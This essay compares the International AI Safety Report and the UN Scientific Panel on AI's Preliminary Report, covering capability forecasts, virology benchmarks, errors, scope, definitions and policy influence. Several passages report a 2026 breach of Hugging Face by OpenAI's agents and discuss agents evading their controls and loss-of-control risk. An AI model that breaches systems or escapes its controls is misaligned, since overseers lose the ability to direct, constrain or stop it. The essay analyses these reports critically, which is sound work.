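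The choice of success rate matters a great deal. According to Bengio and colleagues, the best systems of late 2025 succeeded half the time on tasks that take a person just over two hours, but 80% of the time only on tasks of about 25 minutes. The curve is logistic, so on a logarithmic scale the 99% point is about 3.3 times as far from the 50% point as the 80% point is (ln 99 ÷ ln 4). Going from 50% to 80% divides the task length by five, so going to 99% divides it by about 5^3.3, or 200:

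125 minutes ÷ 200 ≈ 40 seconds

The data are too thin to trust that exact figure, but it shows why a task length means little without a success rate.

Bengio and colleagues keep most of the conditions in their chapter on future capabilities. They say that the tasks are well specified, the success rate is 80%, and systems will handle tasks lasting days by 2030 if the trend continues. They also warn that the tasks leave out the incomplete information of real projects. But their opening list of key developments, which more people will read, says that agents "can now reliably complete" some half-hour tasks. "Reliably" is too strong for an 80% success rate, which their own chapter says is probably too low for many professional uses.

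The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI wrote that the length of "certain software tasks" that agents could complete had been doubling every four to seven months, and that if this continued, agents would soon complete tasks that take programmers days or weeks. It left out the success rate, even beside its chart of the trend. UN News' *'The science is here'* also left out the condition that the trend continue, telling readers that agents "will soon complete tasks that currently take human programmers days or weeks".

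The shortened claim has held up well. By December 2026, leading models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Task lengths that started at half an hour in late 2025 would have reached about an hour and 40 minutes a year later if they doubled every seven months, and four hours if they doubled every four months. The comparison is rough because "often" is a looser standard than 80%, but the forecast without its "if" came closer than the cautious one. Omitting the "if" was still a mistake, because if progress had stalled, readers of UN News would not have known that the forecast depended on a trend.

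### A claim about biological risk

Jasper Götting and colleagues (2025) wrote 322 questions about practical problems in virology laboratories. Expert virologists, who answered questions in their own specialities and could use the internet, averaged 22%. OpenAI's o3 model scored 44% and beat 94% of the experts. The test used only written questions, so it did not measure performance in a laboratory.

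Bengio and colleagues report that o3 could outperform 94% of experts "at troubleshooting virology lab protocols". This is accurate, but without o3's and the experts' scores it sounds closer to mastery than it was. They do note that a novice would still need equipment and regulated materials, and they call the evidence of real-world uplift mixed. Earlier studies had found little or no effect, while a newer one by Anthropic found substantial help with harmless substitute tasks. Bengio and colleagues wanted larger studies. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, which found no clear benefit to novices, came out later the same month.

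The UN panel listed biological misuse among its evidence gaps. It wrote that, according to studies, AI is reducing the expertise needed to make and use engineered pathogens, although the extent of the risk remains "poorly understood". The claim about expertise is stronger than anything Bengio and colleagues concluded from much the same literature, and the panel doesn't name the studies there. A test of written answers can't show that AI makes it easier to deploy a weapon.

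News coverage then changed the claim in opposite directions. The panel's summary lists biotechnology among the fields in which novices might misuse AI. UN News shortened the list to "fraud and disinformation", leaving out biology. The Jerusalem Post's *UN panel warns AI could cause catastrophic harm to science* kept it, and warned in its summary line that people could exploit AI for "biological threats". Its headline seems to garble Bengio's statement that "science currently cannot guarantee" that AI will not cause catastrophic harm.

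That statement came from the press release, which shaped much of the coverage. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) relies on it heavily. The most forceful lines in the release (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026) are personal quotations that the other members had not agreed to. Maria Ressa, the other co-chair, called the risks "to our species" too high. Amandeep Gill, the UN's technology envoy, said the report had put certain realities on the record as "independently verified", but the panel had reviewed existing research without repeating any of the studies.

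Headlines can also change a finding's direction. The panel wrote that the window for shared evidence standards and coordinated oversight "remains open", but The Next Web described it as closing in the headline of *UN's first global AI science panel warns the window to govern* (2026). Assessment bodies cannot control headlines, but they can put a finding and its main condition in the same sentence, so that an editor is less likely to cut the condition.

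### Errors and degrees of confidence

The Preliminary Report also contains small errors. The panel writes that about 60% of American employment in 2018 was in jobs that did not exist in 1940. The report's summary changes this to "over 60% of jobs", gives the starting year as 1945, and omits that the figure is for the United States. Elsewhere, the report describes a "1,000% surge" in security fixes for the Firefox browser, from 20–30 a month in 2025 to 423 in April 2026, but the increase is roughly 1,300% to 2,000%. Neither error affects a conclusion, but a slower review would probably have caught both.

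Bengio and colleagues handle uncertainty better overall. Each of their chapters lists gaps in the evidence, and they show who disagrees with whom. For example, they report a pilot study on whether AI progress might soon compress six years of advances into two. Experts in AI forecasting gave this a median probability of 20%, while people with strong general forecasting records gave it only 8%. The second group raised its estimate to 18% when asked to assume that AI outperforms human researchers on month-long projects. A government can learn more about what to watch for from these separate estimates than from a single average.

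The UN panel is less consistent. Its passage on economic forecasts is very good. Predictions range from a productivity gain of under 1% over ten years to a tenfold rise in output, and the panel explains that experts disagree more about how labour markets will absorb AI than about how fast it will advance. But most of the panel's findings are bullet points with no confidence rating, so a result from one study looks much like a result from 50.

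### How quickly the reports went out of date

The first Safety Report was out of date when it appeared. Writing ended in early December 2024. Later that month OpenAI announced test results for o3, and Bengio added a note about them because they were so much better than earlier results. DeepSeek released R1 nine days before the report was published. The second edition covers evidence published before December 2025, and the UN panel's charts run to spring 2026.

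| Subject | Safety report, February 2026 | UN panel, July 2026 | By December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software tasks | About half an hour, at 80% success | Days or weeks "soon", if the trend continues | Often a day or more |
| FrontierMath | Even chance of 75% by 2030 | 88% on Tiers 1 to 3 | 97.6% on a revised version of the harder Tier 4 |
| Cybersecurity | An agent found 77% of the flaws in a competition | Models found decades-old flaws in major software | Models found weaknesses in cryptography that protects the internet |

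The mathematics forecast proved the least accurate. Within five months of its publication, models had passed the level it predicted for 2030. Bengio and colleagues describe the forecast as covering undergraduate-level problems, but Tiers 1 to 3 also include harder ones. The experts acknowledged their uncertainty but still underestimated the speed of progress. A government that planned around their median forecast would have been years late.

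Some apparent changes in risk between assessments come from different definitions. In February, Bengio and colleagues wrote that current systems lack the capabilities for loss of control, which they define as systems operating outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it. In September, the UN Scientific Panel on AI said that the key risk factors for loss of control had come together in the summer's breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. The panel's definition requires only that humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop a system. The breach would count much more easily under that definition than under the February one, so comparing the two statements doesn't show how much the danger grew in seven months.

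Updates can shorten the delay if they come at the right time. The Safety Report's two updates appeared in October and November 2025, so for most of that year readers had nothing newer than the January edition. The UN panel released its brief on the breach, unedited, about two months after the event, which is fast for an international body.

The haste shows in the press release, where one panel member's quotation contains almost the same sentence twice. More seriously, the announcement goes from a single breach to the statement that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling", and Xinhua based the headline of *Traditional safeguards for AI agents are unraveling* (2026) on that statement. The panel also said that the brief does not predict severe loss of control, but Xinhua's story omits this caution.

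The interpretation of the breach was disputed too. In *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) object that the panel treated the breach mainly as a failure of the model's alignment rather than as OpenAI's failure to oversee its own test. They also question why the panel chose this incident first. The panel partly anticipated the objection by calling neglected basic cybersecurity the "default interpretation and immediate lesson", and one of its members pointed to incident reporting and independent scrutiny in aviation and medicine. But the panel described the agents' behaviour as the graver concern. An independent reviewer might have asked it to justify that ranking, which affects whether a government should start with liability law or with research on training methods.

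Briefs are better suited to subjects that change more slowly. In November the panel published one on what countries need to benefit from AI. UNIN's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building* summarises its finding that countries can benefit without developing frontier models, since applications for specific tasks already have documented benefits in health and agriculture. A new model release is unlikely to overturn that finding within weeks, so the panel would have time to review briefs like this one fully and could keep the unedited format for emergencies.

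### Scope, and the complaint about definitions

Bengio and colleagues held a consultation before narrowing their second edition to emerging risks, where the evidence is most uncertain. They also cited the 2023 Bletchley Declaration, in which governments singled out risks at the frontier. The narrower scope left room for about seven pages on biological and chemical risks, which the UN panel covers in a few sentences. The panel also treats the military aspects of biological misuse as outside its mandate.

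To cover its broad scope, the UN panel gave each of its seven domains a main takeaway, a few pages of bullet points and some case studies. The case studies contain findings that a health or education ministry could act on now and that a report on frontier risks would probably leave out. In Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, machine translation has turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides". In a trial with nearly a thousand secondary school students in Türkiye, an ordinary chatbot improved scores in maths practice by 48%, but the students who had relied on it did worse when tested later. A tutoring version that gave hints improved practice scores by 127% and reduced the later harm.

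*How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* (Salvaggio, 2026) criticizes the panel's definition of AI. In 2019 the OECD defined an AI system as one that pursues "human-defined objectives" and is "designed to operate" with some autonomy. Its 2023 revision dropped both phrases, and the EU's AI Act restored only the reference to design. The UN panel describes machine systems that "perceive, learn and act", with no mention of objectives or designers. Salvaggio argues that policymakers who use the report as a reference will inherit this omission.

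The wording did change as Salvaggio describes, but the rest of the report is better than its definition. Salvaggio quotes the panel's statement that "the primary drivers of harm are design and deployment decisions". The panel also writes that persuasion by AI is "engineered, not inevitable", and that private firms make many decisions about safeguards and release internally. A legislature can avoid the problem by defining the responsible people separately, as the AI Act does with "providers" and "deployers". The risk is greatest if someone copies the panel's definition without the rest of the report.

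Other critics question whether the panel should exist. The Manushya Foundation, a human rights group, calls it redundant because UNESCO and the International Telecommunication Union already do similar work. The panel replies in its report that it is the only standing UN mechanism with a mandate for regular scientific assessment of AI. Fudan University's *First Report of the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI Released* (2026) is much more favourable. It praises the panel for putting developing countries at the centre, but it also notes how little time the members had and calls for more coverage of export controls and of liability for harm caused by AI agents. Its claim that the report moved the debate from competing opinions to an evidence-based consensus is overstated, because the panel reported broad consensus on the report as a whole but did not say how far its members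 agreed on each finding.

### What governments did in Geneva

Governments first discussed the Preliminary Report at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports more than 3,000 attendees and 163 national delegations, while EEAS's *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit* reports more than 4,200 attendees and over 170 countries. The programme in eTrade for all's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* scheduled one hour to present the report, which had been public for five days.

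The report came too late to shape the agenda. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) write in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* that six months of consultations, with more than 1,500 written submissions, had already taken place. Governments had ranked help with building their own capacity first, while most other groups put safety first. The United States took part only at working level, and its representative emphasised adoption and economic growth.

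The co-chairs' summary may draw on the Preliminary Report in one place. It calls for moving beyond access to AI towards the capacity to develop, shape and govern it, which is close to a section heading in the report. But governments had asked for capacity-building before they saw the report, so the panel may only have given them better words for what they already wanted. The dialogue probably influenced the panel too, since the panel had promised to take it into account and then produced its brief on capacity.

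The panel made no recommendations because its co-chairs thought that doing so would politicise its work. This also makes its influence hard to detect, because there is no advice to compare with what governments did. Two days after the panel released its brief on the breach, Bengio called at the UN Security Council for frontier AI to be licensed (Stanciuc, 2026, *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*), which made it harder for outsiders to distinguish the panel's findings from its members' policy views. Members are free to hold such views, but a government that opposes licensing now has an easy reason to dismiss the panel's findings.

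### Whether assessments or events move policy

The clearest evidence that anyone has used these reports concerns their risk categories. Tanner and colleagues summarise a discussion in which policy specialists said that California's SB 53 drew on the Safety Report for its incident-reporting categories, and that the report's division of risks into misuse, malfunctions and systemic risks appears in Chinese AI law. The remarks are anonymous, so this is modest evidence, but the claims are plausible because a legislator drafting a law needs a list of risks and can borrow one without accepting any estimate of how likely each risk is.

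The US administration, which had voted against the UN panel, is a harder test. Its tone on AI risk changed within a few weeks in autumn 2026. On 14 September, President Trump called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax" (Associated Press, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'*, 2026). On 4 October, he announced a task force on AI (*Washington Examiner*, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'*, 2026). By early November, he was saying "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the US far behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed*, 2026).

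The two main reports are poor explanations for this change, because the "hoax" remark came seven months after the second Safety Report and ten weeks after the Preliminary Report. The panel's brief fits the dates better, since it came out between the remark and the task force. But the dates also fit other explanations, including AI company leaders' public calls for limits in September, the rise in AI-assisted cyberattacks, and the approaching midterm elections. The July breach can't explain the timing by itself, because it also came before the "hoax" remark.

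The content of American policy seems to reflect events more than scientific assessments. On 2 June, before the breach and the UN report, Trump signed an order that Tanner and colleagues describe in detail. It lets developers voluntarily give the government up to 30 days of access to a model before release, rules out mandatory licensing, and sets up a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities. Two months earlier, Anthropic had shown that its Mythos model could find serious flaws in widely used software. The order's focus on cybersecurity fits that demonstration better than it fits the Safety Report's long list of risks, although the dates alone don't prove a connection.

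It is also unclear how much policy changed in the autumn, since apart from the task force, most of the change was in Trump's statements. Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026) reports that on 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation".

Assessments may still affect what governments do after an event. An official who has already read about agents evading their controls can recognise a breach as part of a pattern, and may have possible responses ready. A researcher could look for this influence by comparing drafts of a law from before and after an assessment, or by asking the officials who drafted the law which sources they used. The November brief on capacity-building is a clearer test because it did not coincide with a crisis. If governments cite it when they change their budgets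 or training programmes before the next dialogue in May 2027, the brief will be a more likely cause than any single event.
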